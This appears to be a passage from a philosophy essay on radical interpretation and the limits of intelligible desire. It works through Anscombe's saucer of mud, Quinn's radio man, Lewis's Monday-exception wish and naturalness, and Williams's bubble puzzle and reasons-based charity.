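An interpreter who follows Richard Grandy's principle of humanity should have no trouble interpreting her. He has to ascribe attitudes that would make sense for someone in her position, and he knows that people in her position sometimes crave clay. He needs to find a cause for the craving, even if she has no justification for it.

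Collectors are a better example for Anscombe. She mentions a man who collects pieces of bone three inches long, and says that we need to hear them praised before we can understand them as his object. She rightly observes that real collectors don't say "one can want anything, and I happen to want this", except to end tedious questions. A man with four thousand airsickness bags will tell you that one comes from an airline that went bankrupt after a single summer, and that another completes a set.

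But praise of this sort will impress only people who already care about airsickness bags. Rarity does not make a useless thing, such as an unusual stain, worth having. The collector's remarks explain how his wants are connected and would help us predict his bids at an auction, but they do not connect the whole collection to some good that the rest of us recognise. Nor is he likely to be after completeness or the pleasure of expertise, since he probably wouldn't exchange his bags for an equally complete collection of matchboxes that he knew equally well.

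Taste, comfort and symbolism make strange wants easier to understand, as Anscombe said, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have such wants without them.

### The man who turns on radios

Clay-eaters and collectors at least feel drawn to the things they pursue. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines having no such attraction, only a strange state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn cannot see how this state would give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio.

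Smithies and Weiss add that the man will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives. His disposition therefore works together with his beliefs and other wants, as a desire would, and is not a tic. But he feels no attraction to turning the radios on and no discomfort at leaving them off.

Quinn said he was "not at all sure" whether this man has a desire to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss think he does not. They argue that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for him, on reflection, to believe that he has one. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing that counts in favour of turning on radios, and he would have to watch his own behaviour even to discover that he was disposed to do it. So he has no reason to turn them on. But they claim that anything we want for its own sake gives us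 some reason to pursue it, because giving reasons is part of the role that desires play in our ordinary understanding of the mind. It follows that he doesn't want to turn on radios for its own sake.

Smithies and Weiss think the man lacks feeling. In their view, to want something for its own sake is to feel attracted to it or averse to its absence, or to be disposed to feel this way. Michael Smith gives a slightly different diagnosis, that the man would not *like* the radios being on. Smithies and Weiss reply that people can be attracted to things they turn out not to like, such as retirement.

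Smithies and Weiss also discuss Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They hold that he has a reason to drink it, although his reason not to make himself ill is much stronger. They think that basic desires, like perceptions, are neither rational nor irrational. By the same reasoning, someone who felt drawn to a saucer of mud would want it and have some reason to get it, even if he believed the mud was worthless. The radio man's case is different because he feels no such pull. If he felt strongly drawn to each silent radio he passed, he would be merely eccentric, though he would want the same thing as before.

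Many philosophers would say the radio man already has a desire. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the idea that desire is essentially a motivational state the main dogma of the subject, and say that most philosophers since Hume have assumed it. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to do what would help bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, also takes a desire to be basically a disposition to bring about its content. On this Humean view, the radio man wants the radios on whether or not that seems good to him or anyone else.

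A Humean does not have to count every disposition as a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who is disposed to stutter but has no desire to. The Humean can require that a person who desires something be disposed to do whatever she believes will bring it about, and the woman has no such disposition towards stuttering. Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player is harder. The player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. But he would not take other routes to a double fault, such as deliberately hitting the ball into the net. The radio man, by contrast, will take the stairs, borrow a key or buy batteries to turn on a radio.

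We can make the comparison with ordinary wanting more exact. Let turning on a radio have a utility of 1 for him, leaving it off 0, and being blown up −999. If he thinks there is a probability *p* that the radio is wired to a bomb, the expected utility of trying to turn it on is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−999) = 1 − 1000*p*

So he will try if he thinks the chance of a bomb is less than one in a thousand. A man who loved turning on radios, and had the same utilities, would take the same risks. If a preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides choice, the two men have the same preference.

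The disagreement is partly about the word "desire", since Smithies and Weiss accept that a broader class of states combines with beliefs to motivate action. It is also about reasons, because they say that the radio man has no reason to do what he does. But a Humean can agree with that and conclude that some desires give no reasons. Smithies and Weiss rule this out only by holding that a state must give reasons to count as a desire, and an interpreter does not need that requirement to explain and predict the radio man's behaviour.

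The Humean does not have to approve of every desire either. Criticising someone for wanting mud presupposes that he wants it. Smith, who has given one of the clearest statements of the dispositional theory, still asks what could make a desire for something for its own sake open to reasoned criticism. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he looks for the answer in what it is to be an agent.

### Lewis's presumption

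Lewis instead used the saucer of mud to set a limit on what people can intelligibly want, whether or not they could say what is good about it. In "Reduction of Mind" (1994) he says that there is no disputing about tastes, but that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". A bedrock craving is a basic one, for mud itself and not for anything mud might provide.

Lewis attributes the limit to folk psychology, the largely unspoken understanding of minds that people use to explain and predict one another. He thought that folk psychology defines beliefs and desires as whatever inner states come close enough to playing the roles it describes. If part of that description is that people don't have basic cravings for mud, then the limit helps determine what anyone wants, as well as what we find intelligible.

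But Lewis calls the limits "presumptive", and on Elliott's account of his theory they are weaker than the word "unintelligible" suggests. The most important principles, those of fit, connect a person's attitudes to their evidence and behaviour. Presumptions about what people want mainly help to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. Folk psychology also allows for unusual individuals, whose mental states rarely or never have their normal causes and effects. Lewis did not expect it to settle every peculiar case a philosopher could invent, since people developed it for everyday use.

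Suppose a man keeps a saucer of mud on his windowsill, waters it every morning and cuts short his holidays so that it won't dry out. He may have a basic desire for the mud, or he may want something of his own to look after. If he accepts a fern in exchange for the mud, he probably wanted something to look after. If he turns down the fern, a goldfish and a saucer of clean sand, we can keep that more sensible interpretation only by assuming he has odd beliefs about ferns, goldfish and sand. At some point a basic desire for mud will fit his behaviour better, and we should set aside Lewis's presumption.

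The presumption would be decisive if the two interpretations fitted equally well whatever the man did and whatever evidence he received. Lewis would then say that the man wants something to look after. A Humean might say that the structure of the man's brain settles the question, or that nothing does. We can't use Anscombe's example to decide who is right, because her listener has heard only one sentence from the speaker and naturally suspects that there is more to find out.

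The saucer of mud therefore supports a presumption against ascribing strange wants, but not a ban. Anscombe herself allows that the man who guards his odd possessions wants them, and some people do crave earth. Still, if someone seems to want mud for no further reason, we should look hard for another interpretation before accepting that one. Lewis thought that presumptions like this hold a priori, as part of what wanting is. But the example would strike us the same way if basic cravings for mud were possible and merely rare among humans. If the presumption rested only on that rarity, we could infer little from it about a non-human agent, such as a machine that makes paperclips.

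## A wish for long life that excepts people born on Monday

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) proposed another presumption about wants, which is not obviously about humans. He imagined a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thought we should not ascribe this desire to someone if we could just as well take her to want a long life.

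The wish is coherent. If a woman has it and knows she was born on a Monday, she will think 2,000 weeks of life (about 38 years) as good as 4,000, and either better than 4,001. If she knows she was born on a Tuesday, she will prefer longer lives to shorter ones and look both ways before crossing the road, like anyone else. What makes it true, then, that an ordinary woman born on a Tuesday just wants a long life and doesn't have the Monday wish?

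We might say that she wouldn't start counting weeks if she learned that the midwife had written down the wrong date and she was really born on a Monday. That is a good reason not to ascribe the Monday wish to her, but Lewis argued that an interpreter can always get around such reasons by ascribing odd beliefs.

### What it takes to fit

Lewis used two functions, C and V, to describe a person. Both assign numbers to possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything might be, past and future. C gives each world a probability and represents how the person is disposed to form beliefs. To find what she believes after receiving evidence E, we rule out every world in which E is false and scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion. V scores each world for desirability and represents her basic values. The strength of her desire for anything less than a whole world, such as crossing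 the road safely, is the average of V over the worlds in which it happens, weighted by her current probabilities.

C and V *rationalise* a piece of behaviour after evidence E if this average is at least as high for that behaviour as for any alternative. They *fit* the person if any evidence she might receive would put her in a state that causes behaviour C and V rationalise after that evidence.

This is a stricter test than Lewis's Rationalisation Principle of 1974, because an interpretation has to match what the person would do as well as what she does. Elliott gives the example of a man who fears clowns but lives in a town that the circus never visits. He never runs from a clown, but he would if he saw one.

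### Exchanging worlds

Suppose Ruth sends money to a hospital overseas that she will never visit, and gets letters of thanks. In one possible world the hospital treats its patients well, and in another it harms them and forges the letters. Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if the person's evidence and behaviour are the same in both. These two are equivalent, since Ruth reads the same letters and sends the same money.

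A sensible interpretation might give the first world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the second a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. If we ignore all other worlds in which Ruth sends money and reads the letters, the total probability is 1.0 and the weighted value is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9. If we exchange the two pairs of numbers, the total probability is still 1.0 and the weighted value is (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 10) = 9. If keeping the money has a value of 5, both interpretations rationalise sending it. But on the new interpretation, Ruth is confident that the hospital is harming its patients, and she wants it to.

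Bad news might seem to settle the matter. Suppose a newspaper reports that the hospital is abusing its patients, and Ruth stops sending money. It is tempting to conclude that she never wanted them to come to harm. But we can make the same exchange among the worlds in which she reads the report:

| What Ruth has read | What the hospital does | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
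| Letters of thanks | Treats patients well | Probability 0.9, value 10 | Probability 0.1, value 0 |
| Letters of thanks | Harms them | Probability 0.1, value 0 | Probability 0.9, value 10 |
| Report of abuse | Treats patients well | Probability 0.1, value 10 | Probability 0.9, value 0 |
| Report of abuse | Harms them | Probability 0.9, value 0 | Probability 0.1, value 10 |

On both interpretations, sending money has an expected value of 9 after the letters and 1 after the report, so Ruth gives in the first case and stops in the second. On the perverse interpretation, she draws the wrong conclusion each time. The letters convince her that the hospital is harming people, and the report convinces her that it isn't, so she stops giving.

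Lewis argues more generally that fit depends only on the total probability of each class of equivalent worlds and the weighted value within the class, not on which world in the class gets which probability and value. Any decent world is equivalent to others in which everything the person doesn't observe is horrible, and to others in which what she has observed is a terrible guide to the rest. So whenever a reasonable interpretation fits, some perverse ones fit equally well.

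We can bring back the Monday wish with a variant of this method. Schwarz, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, moves all the probability in each class onto a single world. Every class of equivalent worlds includes some in which our woman was not born on a Monday, because midwives, records and relatives can all be wrong. So we can ascribe to her both the Monday wish and an unshakeable belief that she was not born on a Monday. If she finds the midwife's notes, she will think they are forged. Whatever evidence she gets, she will never believe that the exception applies to her, so she will behave like someone who simply wants a long life. In the same way, we could ascribe the Monday wish to everyone alive, including people born on Mondays.

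### Looking for a difference

Lewis called the simplifications in his model "dire", because he had left out intentions, changes in basic values and people's limited grasp of logic, among other things. He conjectured that the argument would still hold if he added them. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, mostly agrees but discusses two complications that might help an interpreter.

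Changes in a person's values might help rule out some interpretations. For example, a man might care more and more about his partner's welfare as long as he is confident that the relationship is loving. Interpretations that differ on whether he is confident will lead to different predictions about what he does in ten years' time, even if they both fit what he does now. Elliott doubts that people's basic values change systematically enough for this to remove much of the problem. If they sometimes change at random, the problem gets worse, because interpretations are then less constrained.

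The other complication is that a person's beliefs and her values may be separate states of her brain. Elliott considers three equivalent worlds with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values 3, 6 and 9. The weighted average value is 7. A second interpretation, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values 7, 7 and 5, also gives 7. But combining the first probabilities with the second values gives 6, and combining the second probabilities with the first values gives 4.5. In principle, then, we might distinguish the two interpretations by considering how the same belief state would affect someone with different values.

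This doesn't work if the second interpretation only rearranges the numbers in the first. If we reverse both original lists, so that the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the values are 9, 6 and 3, no such recombination will distinguish the result from the original. The exchange in Ruth's case is a rearrangement of this kind.

We could perhaps offer Ruth a choice between two bets, one that pays a prize if the hospital treats its patients well and one that pays the same prize if it harms them, and see which she prefers. Schwarz discusses similar bets on the colour of unobserved emeralds. If an act could guarantee that she got the prize just when the hospital treated its patients well, she would not win in any equivalent world where it harmed them, so there would be nothing to exchange. But a real bet pays out on what somebody finds out. An inspector would have to visit the hospital, and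 in some of the equivalent worlds the hospital harms its patients and has bribed him to report otherwise.

Savage's representation theorem assumes that an agent has preferences among ideal bets of this sort, so it does not refute Lewis. Schwarz adds that Lewis's argument does not carry over directly to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it would be evidence for. He guesses that someone could adapt the argument, and it would be odd if people's minds were determinate on one theory of rational choice and wildly indeterminate on the other.

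### Natural properties

Lewis concluded that interpreters need some constraint besides fit. He offered the principle of humanity as part of the answer, but he thought this principle itself needed a distinction between natural and unnatural properties.

Lewis used the word "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous. For example, the Moon, the Eiffel Tower and every trout caught in 1950 share a property that nothing else has. Any two things share infinitely many properties of this kind, so sharing one does not make them alike. A few properties do make the things that share them really resemble each other, and help explain what those things can cause. Lewis called these properties natural, and thought that naturalness came in degrees. His examples of very natural properties are having unit charge and being spherical. Being metallic is less natural, and being the Moon, the Eiffel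 Tower or one of those trout is hardly natural at all.

On one version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", a thing is grue if it is green and someone has observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the ones still underground are blue. Every class of equivalent worlds contains some worlds in which the unobserved emeralds are green and some in which they are blue, so we can interpret a jeweller as believing either. Lewis's principles of charity include a bias towards the belief that emeralds are green, because green is the more natural property. By the same reasoning, they include a bias towards the desire for a long life and against the Monday wish.

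This bias applies to particular things as well as properties. Lewis mentions a cat called Bruce and a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Unlike the chunk, Bruce has a clear boundary, where the density and chemistry of matter suddenly change. If someone says she is fond of Bruce, we should take her to be fond of the cat.

Lewis thought that the content of a belief or desire just is the content that the best interpretation assigns to it, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation good. He compared this with his view that a law of nature is a regularity that belongs to the best system for describing the world. If a good system has to be simple, we need no further explanation of why the laws are simple. He did not mean that people happen to prefer natural properties, or that interpreters should gamble on their doing so, and he denied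 that properties are natural because we take an interest in them. On this view, the presumption against the Monday wish would hold for a Martian as much as for a human.

### Adding and quadding

Lewis made clear that this presumption is not a ban when he discussed a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. A schoolboy doing sums intends to add. Quadding gives the same answer as adding unless one of the numbers is above a certain limit, say a billion, in which case the answer is 5. The boy has never dealt with numbers that large, so we can reinterpret everything he has said and thought about addition as being about quaddition. The puzzle is what makes it true that he intends to add.

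We might look at what the boy would do if he met a larger number, but perhaps he would neither add nor quadd, and would just put his homework aside and complain that it was too hard. Lewis defended what he called the naive solution, that to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get bigger, and to quadd is to do something different. Acts of adding resemble one another more than acts of quadding do, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". If nothing about the boy favours either interpretation, he intends to add.

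But Lewis insisted that someone could intend to quadd. You might say to yourself that it would be fun to tease the philosophers by quadding from now on, and decide to do it. If we still took you to intend to add, we would have trouble explaining what you had just said to yourself. This can be enough to defeat the presumption that you intend to add. Lewis wrote that quaddition "needs something positive in its favour", whereas we can ascribe the intention to add by default.

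The same should apply to the Monday wish. Imagine a woman born on a Monday who counts the weeks she has lived. When she is 4,001 weeks old and very ill, her doctors offer her one treatment that will give her exactly one more week, for a total of 4,002, and another that will give her 104 more, for a total of 4,105. She understands the offer and chooses the single week. We should ask whether she thinks even numbers are lucky, because then her wish would not be basic. But if she has no such belief, and the extra time would not be painful or a burden to anyone, we can interpret her as having the ordinary desire for a long life only by attributing strange beliefs about the treatments to her. The Monday wish then starts to look like the better interpretation.

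In a later passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis writes that some contents "can never be correctly assigned" because, whenever they fit, a more favoured content fits too. This seems to bring back a ban, but it rules out only complete combinations of beliefs and values. The perverse interpretation of Ruth can never be correct, because the sensible one will fit equally well whatever she does. It doesn't follow that nobody could want patients to come to harm. Suppose a donor ignores letters of thanks and sends money only to hospitals that newspapers accuse of abuse. We can say that he wants patients to come to harm and believes the newspapers, or that he wants them to get well and believes the opposite of everything he reads. Both interpretations fit equally well, but the first makes his values worse and the second makes his beliefs worse, so an interpreter could reasonably choose the first.

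Similarly, we should never ascribe the Monday wish to someone together with a conviction that keeps it from ever affecting what she does. But if she has ordinary beliefs about her birthday, and her choices depend on it in the right way, the presumption gives us no reason to deny that she has the wish.

### Is naturalness needed?

Readers of Lewis disagree about how important naturalness was to him, and much of the dispute is about language. Philosophers often attribute to him the view that a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural the candidate meanings are. Schwarz, in *Against magnetism*, argues that there is no evidence that Lewis ever held this view. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride have cited Lewis's letters against Schwarz. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz replies that the letters are compatible with his reading, though he admits that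 a footnote in one of Lewis's papers is hard to explain.

They agree, however, that Lewis appealed to naturalness to settle what people believe and want. Schwarz complains that Lewis said very little about how the naturalness of properties should constrain C and V, and suggests that he may not have needed naturalness. In Schwarz (2006), *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Mary orders mushroom soup. One possible interpretation is that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and believes that the restaurant serves it. We can reject this interpretation without appealing to naturalness, because people don't want or believe such things.

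Schwarz also points out that Lewis left it to fundamental physics to discover which properties are natural. If naturalness helps to fix what Mary wants, then whether she wants soup depends partly on the facts that fundamental physics is meant to discover. It would be surprising if our everyday understanding of one another included that idea.

Elliott goes further and calls naturalness mostly a distraction, because he does not think it is essential to Lewis's theory. In "Reduction of Mind", Lewis listed it alongside his limit on basic desires and another presumption, about which hypotheses people find plausible before they have any evidence.

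Lewis would not have agreed in 1983, when he wrote that we have "no notion how to solve the problem" if all properties are equally eligible. But the examples in this section mostly support his critics. Harming patients is not obviously less natural than treating them well, so naturalness does little to explain why we should reject the perverse interpretation of Ruth. We reject it because it would have her wanting something horrible and learning the wrong lesson from everything she read. Even the version of the Monday wish that fits everyone comes with a dogmatic belief about birthdays that we could reject on its own account.

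Naturalness is more useful where a person has no dispositions that would decide the question, as with the schoolboy and the very large numbers. It also spares us a separate principle for each bizarre desire. Schwarz suggests that we could use such principles instead, for example that people have no basic desire for a saucer of mud. But we would also need one against a desire for long life that excepts people born on a Monday, another for people born in lighthouses, and so on without end. It seems better to have a single presumption against arbitrary exceptions, even if we do not let physicists decide what counts as arbitrary.

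Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, takes a middle position. He thinks naturalness matters to what people mean only because it affects what it is rational to believe, which in turn affects how we should interpret them. He also distinguishes two kinds of naturalness that Lewis treated as one. Metaphysically natural properties appear in the laws of physics and make things resemble one another. Epistemically natural properties are those we can generalise about without special evidence that it is safe to do so. Colours are not very metaphysically natural, but after seeing enough green emeralds we can reasonably expect the next one to be green. Being an electron is very metaphysically natural, but Weatherson doubts that we could generalise from one electron to another unless we already knew that the property was natural.

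He argues that interpretation needs the epistemic kind, and that everyone has to accept some version of it. Without it, our evidence would support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green", and we could never learn anything about emeralds we had not seen. But he leaves open what makes a property epistemically natural. He mentions the possibility that it depends on how humans actually generalise. If so, the presumption would reflect human habits, and we would need a further argument before applying it to a Martian.

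### Strange goals with short descriptions

Suppose someone wants there to be as many spheres as possible, for its own sake. This desire is at least as strange as wanting a saucer of mud, but it is very simple. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that, on Lewis's measure, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. "Sphere" would have a very short definition. A definition of "long life" in terms of fundamental physics would run to many pages, and a definition of "humility" would probably be longer still.

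If naturalness were our only guide, we should therefore be quicker to ascribe a craving for spheres than a desire to be humble. That would be absurd, but Lewis said that the principles of charity would favour "other things as well". These other things, however, must exclude simple but pointless goals without any help from naturalness. Schwarz observes that a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. To presume that people don't have basic desires for mud or spheres, we need a separate view about what is worth wanting or what people tend to want.

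One might reply that the person really wants to live in a world with as many spheres as possible, and that this is not a natural property, since everything in such a world has it, whether or not it is a sphere. Weatherson makes a similar point about living in a world where all emeralds are green. But everything in a world without war likewise has the property of living in such a world, so the reply gives us no special reason to doubt that someone could want spheres.

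Naturalness can even make a strange goal easier to ascribe. Someone might spend thirty years and all her money making spheres, and turn down every offer to make anything else. Her goal could be as many spheres as possible, or spheres until 2100 and cubes after that. If none of her dispositions would settle which, Lewis's presumption favours the simpler goal, and we should say that she wants spheres. But simplicity does not always lead to the right answer, as Williams has argued with a rival interpretation on which a person cares only about her immediate surroundings.

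## A person who cares about nothing beyond their immediate surroundings

Ingrid posts her old winter coat to a cousin abroad, whom she has never met and who never writes back. The obvious explanation is that she wants him to be warm. But Williams (2016) shows in *Representational Scepticism* how to construct a rival interpretation, on which she has no settled view about anything outside a small region around her and doesn't care what is out there. On this interpretation, she wants the coat to go into the postbox, for its own sake, and doesn't care whether she has a cousin.

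Williams calls a person's immediate surroundings her bubble, which contains everything she perceives and everything she directly does. His bubble puzzle is the problem of ruling out interpretations on which she cares about nothing outside it, and it grew out of a brief argument by Lewis. In Williams's example, Karl sees some banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, hits the near end and catches them as they fly up. We would normally say that Karl thinks he lives in an ordinary world and wants to be rich in it. But we could also say that he thinks things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wants to be rich in a world like that. Both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw.

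### The same movements, twice explained

The world might be one of two ways, given everything Ingrid will ever see and do. In the first, a cousin and the rest of the universe exist. In the second, nothing exists outside her bubble, and the parcel vanishes at the edge. The table gives the probability of each if she posts the coat and if she keeps it, and how much she values each result.

| What Ingrid does | What lies outside her bubble | Ordinary interpretation | Bubble interpretation |
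|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the coat | Her cousin and everything else | Probability 0.99, value 10 | Probability 0.5, value 9.9 |
| Posts the coat | Nothing | Probability 0.01, value 0 | Probability 0.5, value 9.9 |
| Keeps the coat | Her cousin and everything else | Probability 0.99, value 4 | Probability 0.5, value 4 |
| Keeps the coat | Nothing | Probability 0.01, value 4 | Probability 0.5, value 4 |

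On both interpretations, posting the coat has an expected value of 9.9 and keeping it has 4, so she posts it. The bubble interpretation replaces her concern for her cousin with an equally strong concern for the posting itself.

We can do the same for everything else Ingrid does because, as Lewis argued, fit depends only on the total probability and average value of each class of equivalent worlds. Lewis exchanged pairs of worlds within a class, but Williams points out that we could also spread the probability evenly, as in the table, or put it all on the world with nothing outside the bubble. We could also leave the probabilities and values inside each class undefined, so that she would have no attitudes about distant things.

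New evidence doesn't rule out this interpretation. Suppose Ingrid reads about a heatwave in her cousin's country and takes the coat out of the parcel. The newspaper is inside her bubble, so there are worlds with the same newspaper and nothing beyond the bubble. We can still say that she wants coats to go into postboxes after reports of cold weather, but not after reports of heat. This is a very strange preference, but it is coherent. Her probabilities add up to 1, she revises them in the standard way, and she always chooses the option with the highest expected value.

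The size of the bubble depends on what we count as your evidence and actions. If you are in a windowless room, the bubble may be the room. It is much larger if you are throwing stones off a mountain and we count smashing the houses below as part of what you directly do. If your evidence is only a pattern of sensations and your actions are only efforts of will, the bubble contains only you. Williams thinks everyone faces some version of the puzzle.

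One possible escape was causal decision theory, which weighs the results of an act by the probabilities of background conditions that the agent cannot affect. Take an example of Williams's, with slightly different numbers. A politician is 98 per cent confident that the world outside her bubble is ordinary, and gives a 2 per cent chance to its being full of hellfire. Announcing a progressive tax is worth 10 to her in the ordinary world and −100 in the hellfire world, while keeping quiet is worth 0 in either. The announcement has an expected value of

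0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8

so she makes it. Suppose she was equally likely to announce the tax or keep quiet. If we exchange the probabilities and values of just the two worlds in which she announces it, the total probability of hellfire rises to 0.5. The announcement is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and she should keep quiet. So Lewis's exchange fails here.

But Williams also shows how to repair it by exchanging the two backgrounds as wholes. We give the hellfire world the ordinary world's 98 per cent probability and all its values, and give the ordinary world the hellfire world's probability and values. The announcement is again worth 7.8, and the politician behaves just as she did before, though she is now nearly certain that there is hellfire beyond the horizon.

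### Would naturalness exclude it?

Lewis hoped to exclude such interpretations by favouring natural properties. This has some force against the beliefs that the bubble interpretation ascribes to Ingrid. Believing that the universe stops where her experience stops is rather like believing that emeralds are blue if nobody has looked at them. But naturalness is less help in working out what she wants. Definitions of "my cousin is warm" and "my coat is in a postbox" in terms of fundamental physics would both be enormously long. Empty space is also much simpler to describe than a universe full of galaxies.

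Williams explained a more general complaint in an interview with Imperfect Cognitions (2015). He imagines people who record lengths as numbers without units, so that a table simply has length 2. Their neighbours do the same but get different numbers. Neither group is mistaken, but each has built an arbitrary choice into how it talks about length. If we choose between interpretations by naturalness, we have to explain why using naturalness isn't equally arbitrary.

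He thinks our purpose in ascribing beliefs and desires gives us such an explanation for charity. We want to find people we can inquire and act with. We inquire and act with people by offering them reasons, which works only if they respond to reasons. There would be no point in discussing the cousin's health with Ingrid if she had no view about whether he existed.

Charity then makes naturalness relevant again. Like Weatherson, Williams suggests in *Normative Reference Magnets* that naturalness matters because it affects what people have reason to believe. Natural properties therefore have an advantage only when people use them to generalise.

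### Making the agent reasonable

Williams responds to the bubble puzzle by requiring that an interpretation make the agent substantively rational as well as coherent. An agent is substantively rational to the extent that she responds as she should to good reasons for belief and action. The correct interpretation is the one that makes her as rational as possible in both respects, given her evidence and how she is disposed to act.

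He developed this theory in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). In a review of the book, Adam Pautz explains it by imagining Sally as a human ancestor without language. The theory starts with her perceptions and simplest decisions, whose contents depend on biological function. Roughly, a state of Sally's brain represents something round if its function is to be caused by round things. These contents are then the evidence and actions that her beliefs and desires have to make sense of.

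Pautz (2021) gives the example of Sally picking a ripe tomato. It is more reasonable to say that she believes there is a tomato in front of her and wants to eat it than that she believes there is a lump of mud and wants to eat that, because what she sees gives her reason to believe that something round and red is there. The bubble interpretation of Ingrid fails in the same way. She has good reason to think that the world continues beyond what she has seen. She also has reason to want her cousin to be warm, and no reason to want a coat in a postbox for its own sake.

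This doesn't mean that nobody could be indifferent to distant things. Suppose Otto pays into an overseas charity because his neighbours admire him for it. When he learns that the charity is a fraud and that his neighbours haven't heard, he keeps paying. He cares only about what happens on his street, but his wants are ordinary, and they explain what he does better than a concern for foreigners would. If Ingrid were indifferent, by contrast, she would be following the news from a distant country closely while caring nothing about what it reported.

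Williams presents his theory as an elaboration of Lewis's, but it is a stronger form of charity. According to Elliott, Lewis took the standards of reasonableness from folk psychology, which he thought credits people with only "a modicum of rationality". Williams's standard is what people really have reason to believe and want, and the correct interpretation must bring them as close to it as possible. Suppose that nearly everyone wants revenge for its own sake, although there is no good reason to. An interpreter who followed Lewis could ascribe this want without hesitation, because folk psychology would lead him to expect it. One who followed Williams would count it against an interpretation if it ascribed this want, and would first consider whether the person was trying to deter others.

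Williams's standard also bases the presumption against a basic craving for mud on the lack of any reason to want mud, rather than on the rarity of such cravings among humans. We can therefore apply the presumption to other creatures, and Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, intends his account to cover octopuses, aliens, group agents and future AI.

### Goals that aren't worth having

This stronger charity is still a presumption. As Pautz notes, Sally can have irrational beliefs and desires, because the correct interpretation only has to minimise her irrationality. Williams says a wildly wrong interpretation might ascribe to you an overwhelming ambition to count the grains of sand in the Sahara. But suppose a man sells his house, moves to the desert and starts counting with tweezers and a ledger. A university offers to pay him to count a small sample and estimate the rest, and he refuses.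 He hides the ledger from journalists. We could say that he wants to be famous and thinks secrecy will make him so, or that he wants to help geologists and thinks sampling is a trick. Each explanation replaces a worthless goal with an unreasonable belief. If we have to add enough such beliefs, we make him more reasonable overall by accepting that he just wants to count the sand.

There is no agreed scale for weighing a worthless goal against a bad belief, so it may be unclear when we have reached that point. Where that point lies may also depend on why we are interpreting him. Williams told Imperfect Cognitions that someone who interprets others only to predict their actions might properly use different constraints. If we only want to know where the man will be tomorrow, we have little reason to resist the obvious answer.

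Williams has said less about worthless goals than about bad moral views. He calls both a basic desire for a saucer of mud and indifference to what will happen to one on future Tuesdays "crazy", and thinks something deeper and more alien is wrong with them than with merely unwholesome desires. He holds that someone who acts on a basic desire for mud is not acting for a good reason, but he does not conclude that nobody could have such a desire.

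Williams argued that if a concept leads people to blame those who do the acts it applies to, it is a concept of moral wrongness, because only then is the blame reasonable. This lets a Kantian and a utilitarian disagree about what is wrong, rather than mean different things by "wrong". Williams's main example of an agent with alien values, Sarpek the Klingon, tests this argument. Sarpek lives by a code of personal honour and blames Theresa for being kind, and it is hard to see how interpreting his judgements as judgements about wrongness could make him reasonable.

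Williams considers several possibilities. Given his upbringing, Sarpek may be justified both in judging that kindness is wrong and in blaming Theresa for it, in which case he is no harder to interpret than anyone else. If the judgement is justified but the blame isn't, he can't be fully reasonable, but no other interpretation would make him more reasonable. If neither is justified, we might make his beliefs more reasonable by taking them to be about something other than morality, but that would make his blame less reasonable, and there might be no fact about which interpretation is right. Williams leaves the choice between these possibilities to moral theory, but he assumes that Sarpek's views are about morality and are repugnant, and he doesn't try to reinterpret them to remove the repugnance.

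Sarpek may well eat when he is hungry and avoid pain for its own sake. Not all his goals are worthless, so what Williams says about him does not settle whether an agent could have only worthless goals.

### Reasons in the foundations

If Williams is right, what Ingrid wants depends partly on what there is reason to want. This is surprising if we hoped to explain the mind in purely natural terms. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, objects that Williams would also have to explain rationality in natural terms, which is a huge task if it can be done at all. Williams does not attempt a full reduction. Pautz reports that Williams allows that normative facts may depend on physical facts even if we can't define them in physical terms. That would keep the theory consistent with physicalism, but it leaves much of the explanation still to be given.

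Williams readily accepts that his theory also makes psychology depend on controversial claims about reasons. Some philosophers think that all our reasons for action come from what we already want. If they are right, there is nothing wrong with wanting to count sand for its own sake, and the theory gives us no presumption against ascribing that want. Williams likewise acknowledges that his argument about wrongness assumes that moral reasons apply to people whatever their aims, and that otherwise it works only for people who share a certain aim.

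Chalmers doubts that substantive reasons help at all to determine what people think. We can easily imagine and interpret people who are completely amoral. It is only a little harder to imagine someone who refuses to learn from experience, such as a man who becomes more confident that the stove is cool each time it burns him. But we struggle to imagine someone who can't follow the simplest deductions, or who regularly does what he thinks will frustrate his aims. Chalmers takes this as evidence that deduction and means-end reasoning matter much more to interpretation than morality or induction.

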